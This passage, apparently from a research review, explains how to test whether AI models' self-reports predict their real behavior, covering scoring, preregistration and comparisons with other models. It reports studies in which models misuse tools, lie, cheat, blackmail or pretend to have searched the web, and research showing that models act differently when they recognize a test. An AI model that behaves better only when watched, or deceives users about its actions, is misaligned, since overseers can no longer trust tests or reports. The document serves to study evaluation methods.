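Suppose a model reports that it would never misuse its tools, and it doesn't misuse them in 30 trials. If its true misuse rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misuse in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is an approximate 95 percent upper bound on the rate. Thirty clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials, and showing it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

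Thirty trials also can't distinguish "never" from a small percentage. A model that misuses its tools 2 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of showing no misuse in 30 trials. Pooling trials across situations tightens the bound only on the average rate. If 85 situations with 30 trials each show no misuse, the upper bound on the average rate is about 0.12 percent, assuming all 2,550 trials are independent. The upper bound for any single situation is still about 10 percent, and the misuse might be concentrated in one of them.

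Rare behavior also lowers the noise ceiling. If the rates average 1 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, 30 trials per situation give a reliability of about .23 and a ceiling of .48. An investigator can raise the rates by making the situations more tempting, but the self-report question must then describe those situations, and the result may not apply to ordinary use.

### Choosing a score

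Correlation, mean absolute error and signed bias compare predicted rates with measured rates. Two other scores compare each prediction with the outcome of each trial. The *Brier score* is the average of $(\hat{y} - o)^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't. The *log score* is the average over trials of $-\ln \hat{y}$ when the behavior occurred and $-\ln(1-\hat{y})$ when it didn't. Lower is better for both, and both are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

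Imagine 100 situations. In 90 of them the model never misuses its tools, and in the other 10 it does so 20 percent of the time, so the overall rate is 2 percent. With enough trials to make noise negligible, four possible self-reports would score as follows:

| Self-report | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" everywhere | undefined | 2.0 points | −2.0 points | .0200 | infinite |
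| 2% everywhere | undefined | 3.6 points | 0 | .0196 | .098 |
| 5% if safe, 30% if risky | 1.00 | 5.5 points | +5.5 points | .0193 | .099 |
| The true rates | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | .0160 | .050 |

The third self-report is much more useful to a developer than the first two because it identifies all 10 risky situations. Yet it has the worst mean absolute error of the four, while "never" has the second best, after the true rates. When a behavior is rare, answering "never" for every situation produces a small average error. Mean absolute error is even more misleading on single trials, where "never" has the lowest expected error for any behavior that occurs less than half the time.

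Positive and negative errors cancel out in signed bias, so "2 percent everywhere" looks perfect by that measure. The third self-report gets the same correlation as the true rates would, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the rates.

The Brier score ranks the self-reports sensibly, but their scores are close together. Each score equals the average squared error in the predicted rates plus the average of $p(1-p)$, the unavoidable uncertainty about single trials. The second term is .016 here, at least four fifths of every score in the table. An investigator can subtract it or report the improvement over a constant prediction.

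The log score penalizes false certainty most severely, since a single misuse makes the score for "never" infinite. This is appropriate if the model's answer meant that misuse was impossible. But a model that must answer with a whole-number percentage may report 0 when its estimate is 0.3 percent. The investigator could count 0 as 0.5 percent, which gives "never" a log score of about .111, or as 1 percent, which gives about .102. Because this choice changes the result, the investigator should fix it in the scoring rule before seeing any behavior.

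## Fixing predictions in advance and finding new tasks

Writing the scoring rule in advance does little good if the investigator has already seen the behavior or if the model's training data included the tasks. A successful prediction is more valuable the more thoroughly the investigator kept information about the outcome from influencing it.

### Levels of separation

The table runs from the weakest separation to the strongest, with examples from the pushback test.

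| Level | Example | Threats it removes | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to known behavior | The investigator chooses the wording that best matches last month's rates. | None | Fitting and every route of leakage |
| Held-out split | The investigator chooses a wording on 34 subjects and scores it once on the other 23. | Fitting to the final data | The investigator may have seen the held-out rates, and the model may have read them in training. |
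| Outcome-blinded | A company keeps last month's logs locked until the investigator has filed the predictions. | Any influence of the results on the investigator's choices | Readers have to trust the lock. |
| Behavior not yet produced | The investigator files the predictions and then runs the test. | Any look at the outcomes before the prediction | Earlier runs may have revealed the rates, and the developer may have tuned the model on the tasks. |
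| Tasks or models that did not exist at registration | Someone writes new tasks, or a company releases a new model, after the registration. | With new tasks, memorized material and tuning on the benchmark. With a new model, a question fitted to one particular model. | Graders who have seen the predictions, noisy rates, vague questions and evaluation awareness |

Testing a model's behavior after the prediction helps only if nobody has measured the same rates before, because an unchanged model will give much the same rates again.

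New tasks and new models solve different problems. A model released next month may have trained on this month's benchmark, including any published rates, so its self-reports could still come from memory. A current model can't have memorized results for new tasks, but the investigator may have spent weeks adjusting the question to suit that model.

With a future model, the investigator can register the question and the scoring but not the percentages, because the model can't answer yet. Once the model is released, the investigator collects its percentages and files them before measuring the behavior. A public registration could end up in the model's training text, so it may be wise to keep the registration under embargo until the test is over.

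### How far self-report studies have gone

No published study seems to have registered a model's self-reports and then tested them on tasks written afterwards, although the field is so new that one could easily have gone unnoticed. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their predictions before scoring the held-out situations, which they did only once, but those situations came from existing tests.

*The Quine Test* (2026), a study of how much of a model's "self" survives its own description, comes fairly close to prospective validation. The investigators recorded the design and their predictions for five experiments before the first call to a model. But these were the investigators' own predictions about how the experimental conditions would turn out, and the replications reused the same measurement.

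In two other studies, models predict something about themselves. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents developing an algorithm had to state, before the evaluation, the range its score would fall in. The scores landed inside the range only 32 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the setup. Most of the other scores fell below it, and the predictions didn't improve as a run went on. This is a real prospective test, but the agents were predicting the quality of their code, not a disposition such as giving way to users.

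*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes a method in which a model forecasts whether fine-tuning will make it misaligned. The forecast is about a version of the model that doesn't exist yet. However, the model might forecast well by reading the training data carefully, which an outside forecaster could also do.

### What to register

Two recent papers offer templates for registering experiments on language models: Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, and Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Neither paper is about self-reports, but most of their entries carry over to the pushback test:

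| What to fix | Entry for the pushback test |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier and access dates. For a future model, a rule that lets an outsider decide whether a release qualifies. |
| Prompts | The full text of the opening instructions, the self-report question and the user's objection |
| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words), the maximum length and the number of repeats |
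| Exclusions | One retry for an unreadable answer, after which the investigator drops it. A limit on unusable answers, beyond which the investigator drops the model. |
| Scoring | The formula for each score, and the value that replaces a prediction of 0 percent |
| Baselines | The predictions that the self-report has to beat, filed at the same time |
| Failure | The result that would count against the self-report |
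| History | The number of wordings and models that the investigator has already tried |

Thomas and colleagues set the limit on unusable answers at 50 percent. The entry for history comes from Vaccaro, who points out that readers need to know if a researcher tried fifteen prompts before registering one, even though doing so is not necessarily wrong.

Some investigators also fix technical details in advance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports a registration that named the graphics card and its driver. It required the investigators to resend the identical request after any technical failure, so that they could not use a lost answer as an excuse to seek a different one. The registration allowed one change of both card and driver before the main run, and the investigators needed it. Allowing for a likely change in advance is better than having to explain a breach later.

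The entry for failure needs the most thought, because a vague one lets the investigator call any disappointing result inconclusive. Suppose a developer has no use for self-reports that correlate below .30 with the measured rates. The investigator could register that the self-report passes if the 95 percent interval for the correlation lies entirely above zero, and fails if it lies entirely below .30. With 57 subjects, the self-report would pass if the correlation were about .26 or higher and fail if it were about .04 or lower, and any result in between would be inconclusive.

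Under this rule, a useless self-report would fail about 62 percent of the time, and one with an expected correlation of .30 would pass just as often. With 100 situations, both figures rise to about 86 percent. An investigator who makes this calculation before registering may decide to write more situations first.

### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues were concerned about *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis after the fact to get a statistically significant result. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can do this by changing the prompt until the labels support the desired claim. Under their protocol, the researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

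The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks with a known answer. In the first, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any "AI" label is false. In the second, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. They tried 11 configurations that differed in wording, sampling settings or the number of items per prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI or picked the later day in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

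They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that produced a false result on GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, only one did so again on Grok 4.20. The registration didn't list GPT 5.4 among the models already tried, but starting from GPT 5.3 instead would strengthen the finding, since none of that model's five false results carried over. Across all 20 models, 14 released before the registration and six after it, a false result did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

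It is hard to tell how much of this comes from changing the model. On the diary task, about 24 percent of all usable combinations of model and configuration gave a false result, and 27 percent of the false results recurred on the next model. A configuration that had given a false result once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to give one again. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53 about 31 percent of the time. Many of the diary hacks were probably luck, and new diaries might have exposed them as well as a new model did. On the reviews, 12 percent of combinations gave a false result and 26 percent of those results recurred, so some configurations seem to have a real bias that new models share.

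The protocol still blocked at least 60 percent of hacks when Thomas and colleagues assumed that a researcher would register the most promising one. When they built a real effect into the diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day of the study period would have waited a median of 10 days for the next release. Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six later models still gave a false result under at least one configuration.

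To use this protocol for self-reports, an investigator would register one question and its scoring, then collect both the percentages and the behavior from the next eligible model. Success would show that the question works on a model nobody had tuned it for, but not that an earlier model's percentages still hold.

### Forecasting misbehavior before release

A company about to release a model also wants to know how it will behave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to forecast this at OpenAI. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model with a fixed grading prompt then marked whether each reply showed a given kind of misbehavior. The forecast was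 the share of replies that did. After the release, the same grader marked the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The outcomes came from a period between 7 and 21 days after the release, so by April the behavior had already happened, and Williams and colleagues rightly call the April forecasts outcome-blinded. Only the March forecasts were prospective. (Williams and colleagues place 6 March before the release, while Thomas and colleagues date the release to 5 March. On either account, the measurement period had not begun.)

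The team registered two comparisons. One was with the previous model's rates, which amounts to forecasting no change. The other was with forecasts from "Challenging Prompts", a standard OpenAI test of real prompts that had previously provoked misbehavior. The table gives *p*-values for the claim that the simulation was more accurate.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
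|---|---|---|
| 6 March, prospective | .64 | .13 |
| 20 April, outcome-blinded | .20 | .006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | .66 | .047 |

The forecasts that preceded the behavior didn't significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but the team then found two errors that had made the simulation look better than it was. One was in the calculation for Challenging Prompts, and the other was a copying mistake that put one of the previous model's rates at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of about 268. Williams and colleagues report all three stages and warn that the last result is not confirmatory, although its p-value is below .05.

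The previous model's rates were hard to beat as predictions because many of them barely changed. The simulation was closer than the old rate in three of the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in eight of the 11 whose rates changed more. Developers care most about changes, so the simulation may be more useful than the overall comparison suggests, although 11 categories is a small sample.

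High correlations are easy to get in this kind of study because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, 40 of them retrospective, predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. For the nine kinds of forbidden content that Challenging Prompts covers, the simulation's predictions correlate at .92 with GPT-5.4's rates on the same scale, but the previous model's rates already correlate at about .88. A model could likewise get a high correlation for its self-reports just by reporting that extremism is rarer than sexual content.

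The largest miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This should have reproduced the real rate unless the simulation differed from the live system. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold. An investigator whose self-report test produces a large miss can make a similar check before concluding that the self-report was wrong, since the model may have had different tools in the test than in real use.

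The study never asks GPT-5.4 for a prediction. Researchers could easily add one by asking the new model how many of 100,000 replies would contain each kind of misbehavior and recording its answers with the other forecasts.

### Objections to registering AI experiments

A common objection is that AI experiments are too quick and cheap for registration to be meaningful. A team can run the pushback test, write the registration later that day and present the result as a prediction. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be".

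Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying the model, instructions, question and similar choices. Each version tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the tendency of an initial number to draw later estimates toward it. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects much stronger than those usual in people, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion. Publishing the code wouldn't reveal this selection, because rerunning it reproduces only the reported version.

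This shows that searching is a serious problem, but not that registration stops it. Researchers using Vaccaro's template must disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they haven't started collecting data, and both statements depend on their honesty and memory. Registration constrains a careless or dishonest team only if the outcome could not have existed when they registered. That is the main reason to wait for a new model, or to have someone else write new tasks.

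Critics also say that any single registered version is arbitrary. If 20 wordings are equally reasonable, they argue, one of them shouldn't decide whether a model has self-knowledge. Vaccaro concedes that no single study can cover all the reasonable versions, but points out that researchers can register a set of them with a rule for combining the results. For the pushback test, an investigator could register five wordings, average the five percentages for each subject, and also report the correlation for each wording. This prevents the investigator from choosing the most favorable wording after seeing the results, though all five wordings may still be poor.

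The last objection concerns when a plan was written. Many researchers "freeze" a plan by computing a *hash*, a short string derived from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not when someone wrote it. Researchers who keep the hash private can compute it after seeing the results, or make ten plans and reveal the one that worked. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, hashed their plan on their own computer and acknowledge that no third party timestamped it. They also disclose 44 amendments, many of which followed from results on their development data. *The Quine Test* relied on timestamps from its version-control system, which records changes to files, and likewise notes that this is not an external registry.

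The critics are right about private hashes, but the problem is easy to fix. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* deposited its plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. It kept the plan under embargo and published part of the plan's hash, so readers have an outside date and can check that the file hasn't changed. Registries also make it harder to file many plans and reveal only one. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public once its embargo ends.

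Readers also need evidence that the behavior came after the plan. The release date of a new model provides this. For an existing model, the investigator needs a dated record from someone else, such as the model provider's logs.

### Making tasks new in substance

Changing the names and numbers in an old task, such as the parties in a law question, produces a new item but not a new kind of task. New questions in the 57 exam subjects test whether the model's percentages hold for fresh items. Questions in a subject outside the 57, such as maritime insurance, test whether the model can predict a rate that nobody has measured. An hour-long argument about a business plan tests whether the model's self-knowledge extends beyond exams. The investigator should state in the registration which of these the prediction covers.

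The safest material appears after both the model's training and the registration, such as a new regulation, the manual for a new product or next month's conversations with users. Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Old public chats are therefore a usable source of realistic tasks, but a model may have trained on them.

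In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) describe a procedure that turns any rulebook into tasks. It extracts each obligation from the text, and three language models judge whether an AI assistant could keep or break it in a single response. For each obligation that passes, the procedure generates a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and a request under pressure. The investigators then freeze the tasks so that every model faces the same ones. Their rulebooks included OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications for their own models, which are not new to those models. But an investigator could register the procedure now and apply it to a rulebook published later.

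Such an investigator should expect to lose much of the material. A majority of the judges accepted only 489 of 1,003 obligations. Rhodes and Singer had registered a prediction that 60 to 90 percent of the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act would pass, but only 39.3 percent did. They also withheld 88 accepted rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the model providers prohibit. Tasks generated in this way may therefore leave out some of the most dangerous behavior.

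It may seem impossible to register a model's predictions about tasks that don't exist, but the investigator can do it in stages:

1. Register the question template, the scoring and the instructions for the people who will write the tasks.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen any results write the tasks, with a short description of each situation.
3. Give the model the descriptions without the tasks, and collect its percentages in separate conversations.
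4. Deposit the percentages with the registry.
5. Have other people run the tasks and grade the behavior without seeing the percentages.

To check whether the tasks are new enough, the investigator can pair each new situation with the most similar old one and see how well the old rates predict the new ones. If the old rates predict the new ones very well, a model that had only memorized its old rates would also appear to have self-knowledge.

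New material can also contain too few cases of what is being predicted. In the two months that Lin and colleagues set aside for their final test, only five price spikes began. The share of moments with a spike in the next 24 hours had fallen from 14 percent in the development data to 1.6 percent, so the test was almost entirely inconclusive. An investigator can guard against this by registering a minimum number of occurrences and a rule for adding tasks until the behavior reaches that number.

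### When the model recognizes the test

A forward test can follow all the rules above and still mislead because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives in to 30 percent of real users but only 10 percent of users in tests it recognizes. If it predicts 30 percent, the test will make its accurate prediction look wrong. If it predicts 10 percent, the test will confirm the prediction, and the developer will underestimate the problem by a factor of three.

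Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. They relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, so they would probably recognize the pushback test easily. Simulated conversations built from real ones came much closer to real use, with rates on three measures of evaluation awareness within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

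Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the expectation that models behave better when they are being tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test.

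A newer model may react differently to signs of testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if the result holds up, an investigator who found that one version ignores signs of testing can't assume the same of the next.

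Using situations from real conversations is the best protection against the model behaving differently because it recognizes a test. Where that isn't possible, the investigator can add a line announcing a test to some trials, and a line that also states the test's purpose to others, to see how much the rates change. The self-report question should say whether it concerns a test or ordinary use, and asking about both would show whether the model expects to act differently.

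The registration also needs a rule for trials in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. Dropping them would leave the trials in which the model was less suspicious or merely didn't mention its suspicion, and these may differ in other ways. It is safer to keep every trial and report the rates with and without such mentions. This comparison depends on reasoning that investigators can read and trust. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If that continues, a transcript that never mentions a test will become weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

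## Comparing the self-report with predictions that do not consult the model

A model can pass a forward test without self-knowledge. Suppose it predicts that it will back down more often on law questions than on geography questions, and a later test confirms this. The prediction may rest only on the general idea that chatbots back down when a question is open to argument. Most other models, or a person who had never used this one, could have made the same prediction.

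The source of a forecast can matter even to a developer who only wants the forecast, because general knowledge about AI assistants fails when one model behaves worse than its peers, which is when a warning would be most useful. If training accidentally made a model unusually likely to misuse its tools, a forecast based on typical assistants would understate the risk, however well it had worked for other models.

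### The comparisons to run

The table lists four comparisons, using the pushback test as the example.

| Comparison | What the investigator does | What it means if it predicts as well as the self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' measured behavior | Averages the rates at which several other models give way in each subject | The self-report may only reflect a pattern that models share. |
| The same question about AI agents in general | Asks the model how often "a capable AI assistant" would change its answer | Asking about "you" adds no accuracy. |
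| Other models' self-reports | Asks other models how often they would give way themselves | The model may be describing assistants in general. |
| An outside analyst | Gives another model the same information, such as the rates measured so far | The useful information is in the record, and any reader can use it. |

The model under test answers the question about AI agents in general, so that question is not strictly a baseline. It is still the easiest comparison to run, and it works even for behavior that nobody can measure. Other models' measured behavior is available only if someone has run the same test on them.

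A self-report can be less accurate than the average of other models and still contain something that the average misses. A *partial correlation* tests for this. Let $x$ be the self-report, $y$ the model's measured rates and $z$ the average rates of the other models. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ that remains after accounting for $z$ is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

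If the self-report correlates .40 with behavior, the other models' average correlates .70 with it, and the two predictors correlate .50, then the partial correlation between self-report and behavior, controlling for that average, is only .08. Nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge is knowledge of what models have in common. Even a clearly positive partial correlation doesn't prove self-knowledge, since the model may know something about assistants in general that this group of models doesn't reflect.

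Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as $1-(r_{yz}/c)^2$, where $r_{yz}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If the correlation is .60 and the ceiling is .80, the share is 44 percent. If the share is close to zero, even a perfectly accurate self-report could hardly predict the model's rates better than the other models' average does, so failing to do better is little evidence against self-knowledge.

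### Nine evaluations and twelve entries

Blandfort and Pawar ran all of these comparisons on nine public evaluations. Their 12 model entries came from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. For eight of the evaluations, they chose each prediction method's settings on development situations, froze those settings, and scored the held-out situations once. The ninth, on agentic misalignment, had no development situations, so they used the settings that had worked best elsewhere.

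The most generous version of the self-report gave the model the exact test material, which for the pushback test meant each exam question and the user's objection. The model predicted its behavior on up to 20 items, and the investigators averaged the predictions for each subject. The table shows the average correlation with measured rates for this version, the direct self-report and two of the comparisons.

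| Behavior | Self-report from a description | Self-prediction from the exact items | Exact items, AI agents in general | Other models' measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −.11 | .26 | .26 | .31 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | .00 | .06 | .43 | .46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | .06 | .43 | .40 | .83 |
| Giving way under pushback | .03 | .37 | .43 | .67 |
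| Choosing wrong answers that earn more points | .02 | .29 | .38 | .89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | .01 | .11 | −.09 | −.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | .08 | .22 | .02 | .38 |
| Lying under pressure | .08 | .20 | .37 | .73 |
| Blackmail, leaking and similar acts | .19 | .18 | .27 | .30 |
| Average | .04 | .24 | .28 | .53 |

Seeing the items was clearly helpful, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well. The average difference between the two questions was −.03, with a 95 percent interval from −.10 to .03.

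The average of other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (.35 against .24). This comparison slightly favors the average, because averaging cancels some of the errors in the answers. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers separately, they correlated .27 with the model's own behavior and .25 with the behavior of other models.

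Models also had no special advantage in predicting their own behavior from a record of it. When each of the six smaller models read some of its own measured rates and predicted the rest, the average correlation was .24, compared with .25 when it read another model's record and predicted that model's behavior.

The partial correlations are slightly more favorable to the self-report. After accounting for other models' behavior, the direct self-report added nothing detectable (.04, with an interval from −.06 to .14). Self-prediction from the exact items added .12 (.05 to .20), mostly on demographic bias and pushback. This is the best evidence in the study that models' self-predictions draw on information about themselves, but a model that was only good at interpreting the items could produce the same result.

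Similarity between models doesn't fully explain the poor results. The model-specific share was only about 4 percent for exam accuracy, so the failure there is uninformative. But it was about 97 percent for breaking the airline's policy, and the self-reports still correlated only .01 with behavior. This result needs some caution because the test had only seven held-out situations. In the version with exact items, the model also saw only the start of a conversation that could run for 40 steps.

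### What asking about "you" changes

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changed their answers, mostly in a flattering direction. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the figures they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave higher figures for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the held-out results, so it is descriptive, although they had registered the prediction that self-reports would understate the rates.

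One reason may be that models treat "would you" as a question about policy and answer "I would not", which is a reasonable statement of a rule but a poor estimate of how often they break it. On the pushback test, Llama 3.3 70B's self-reported rate of giving way was 0 percent in every subject. In a follow-up experiment with paired questions, models answered exactly 0 about themselves and a higher number about assistants in general for 27 percent of items. The reverse happened for 3 percent.

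When a developer has to ask a model, Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question with the exact items. Its average bias was −2 points, compared with −9 for the self-report. Its individual predictions were no more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 24 points compared with 23 for the self-report. The general question mostly replaced understatement with errors in both directions, so a developer who needs the size of a rate still has to measure it. For the exam that awards more points for wrong answers, the general question without the items overstated the rate by 31 points, while the self-report was 2 points too low.

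### What freezing the settings revealed

Blandfort and Pawar registered 13 predictions before scoring the held-out situations. Nine were correct and one was partly correct. In that one, they identified the evaluations with the least model-specific variation, but one of the two they expected to have the most ranked fourth.

The most instructive of the three that failed concerns self-knowledge. In the development data, models' answers fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior by .21 for misuse under pressure and .17 for exam accuracy. Neither advantage persisted in the held-out data, as the section on auditing described. The misuse test had only ten held-out situations per model, so chance alone gives each correlation a standard deviation of about .33. The development result was probably luck, though the held-out result is too noisy to rule out a small advantage.

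The second failure involved a different kind of forecast, in which another model writes practice scenarios and the investigators measure how the model under test behaves in them. Showing that other model the real test items improved these forecasts by .22 in the development data, but the change in the held-out data was −.01.

The third concerned scale. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to show that any advantage of frontier models in self-report was smaller than .05. The estimate was .02, but the interval ran from −.12 to .17, so they could report only that they detected no improvement. Across the 12 entries, models that scored higher on the exam questions tended to give better self-reports, but the correlation of .48 was not significant (*p* ≈ .12). A real trend might appear with more models.

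### Training on the record moves the target

Ordinary models describe themselves poorly, so a developer might try to teach them to do it better. As the section on leakage described, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on the models' own measured rates of agreement, but the gains did not carry over reliably to other behavior. The training also changed the models' behavior, so their self-reports could be judged against what they did before training or what they did afterwards.

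The trained tendency was how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The table covers the 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Shift in the tendency | Correlation of new self-reports with behavior after training | Correlation of new self-reports with behavior before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .27 | .93 | .74 |
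| Qwen2.5 72B | .12 | .85 | .95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .05 | .95 | .94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .04 | .72 | .71 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a tuned model partly describes the model it was before tuning. Their figures support this for Qwen, whose reports fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. The figures don't seem to support it for Llama, which changed most, because its reports fit its new behavior much better than the old behavior it had trained on. Training may have moved Llama's behavior closer to its reports. Either way, an investigator who scored the reports only against the old rates would have misjudged both models.

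The comparison predictions also have to be recalculated after training. On the demographic bias test, Gemma's self-report improved by .41, but the average of other models' behavior also became a better predictor of Gemma, by .12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of .29 that might be self-knowledge. The same subtraction reduces Llama's gain from .22 to .09.

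### What the study can't settle

All nine evaluations are public. Blandfort and Pawar argue that familiarity with the evaluations should help models answer questions about them, which would make the failure more convincing. This argument is reasonable for the direct self-report but less clear for the comparisons, since familiarity could equally help a model describe AI agents in general.

The study was concurrent and drew its held-out situations from existing tests, so it doesn't show whether a model can forecast its behavior on tasks written later.

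In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model never misbehaved in any held-out situation, so there was no ranking to predict. Eight of the nine involved frontier models, so the comparison between frontier and smaller models relies on four simpler evaluations, none of which involves long tasks with tools. The results don't show whether the models that never misbehaved are well behaved or recognized the tests.

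### Where models do predict themselves better

Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model goes back to Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about properties of a single response, such as "What would be the second character of your output?" or whether the model would choose an option that favors wealth. They fine-tuned one model on about 30,000 answers to such questions about itself, and a second model on the same kind of data about the first. If a model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer can't get, it should predict itself better than the second model does.

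Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the other model did. On types of prompt that neither model had trained on, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. A difference in ability can't explain an advantage in both directions. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

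Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's responses, with no questions about itself in the training data. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

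These are the best reasons to think that models have some privileged access, but the same paper also reports its limits. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which is the target most like the pushback test. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5 percent of the time.

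*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another objection. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Researchers who controlled for similarity found no additional advantage for self-prediction. An advantage due to similarity is still useful to someone relying on a self-report, but a closely related model could provide much of it. Investigators should therefore include the most similar model available, such as the previous version, among the outside predictors.

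*Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026) found that models did better on tasks about their own behavior than other models did (*p* = .021), without any fine-tuning. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes predicting a word of an answer, working out which of several paraphrased prompts led to a response, and guessing a secret word from clues the model itself had written. The paper compared each model with an average over other models and didn't control for similarity, so the result doesn't answer the objection about resemblance. All of these tasks also concern particular responses, not rates across situations.

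### When a model explains its own decision

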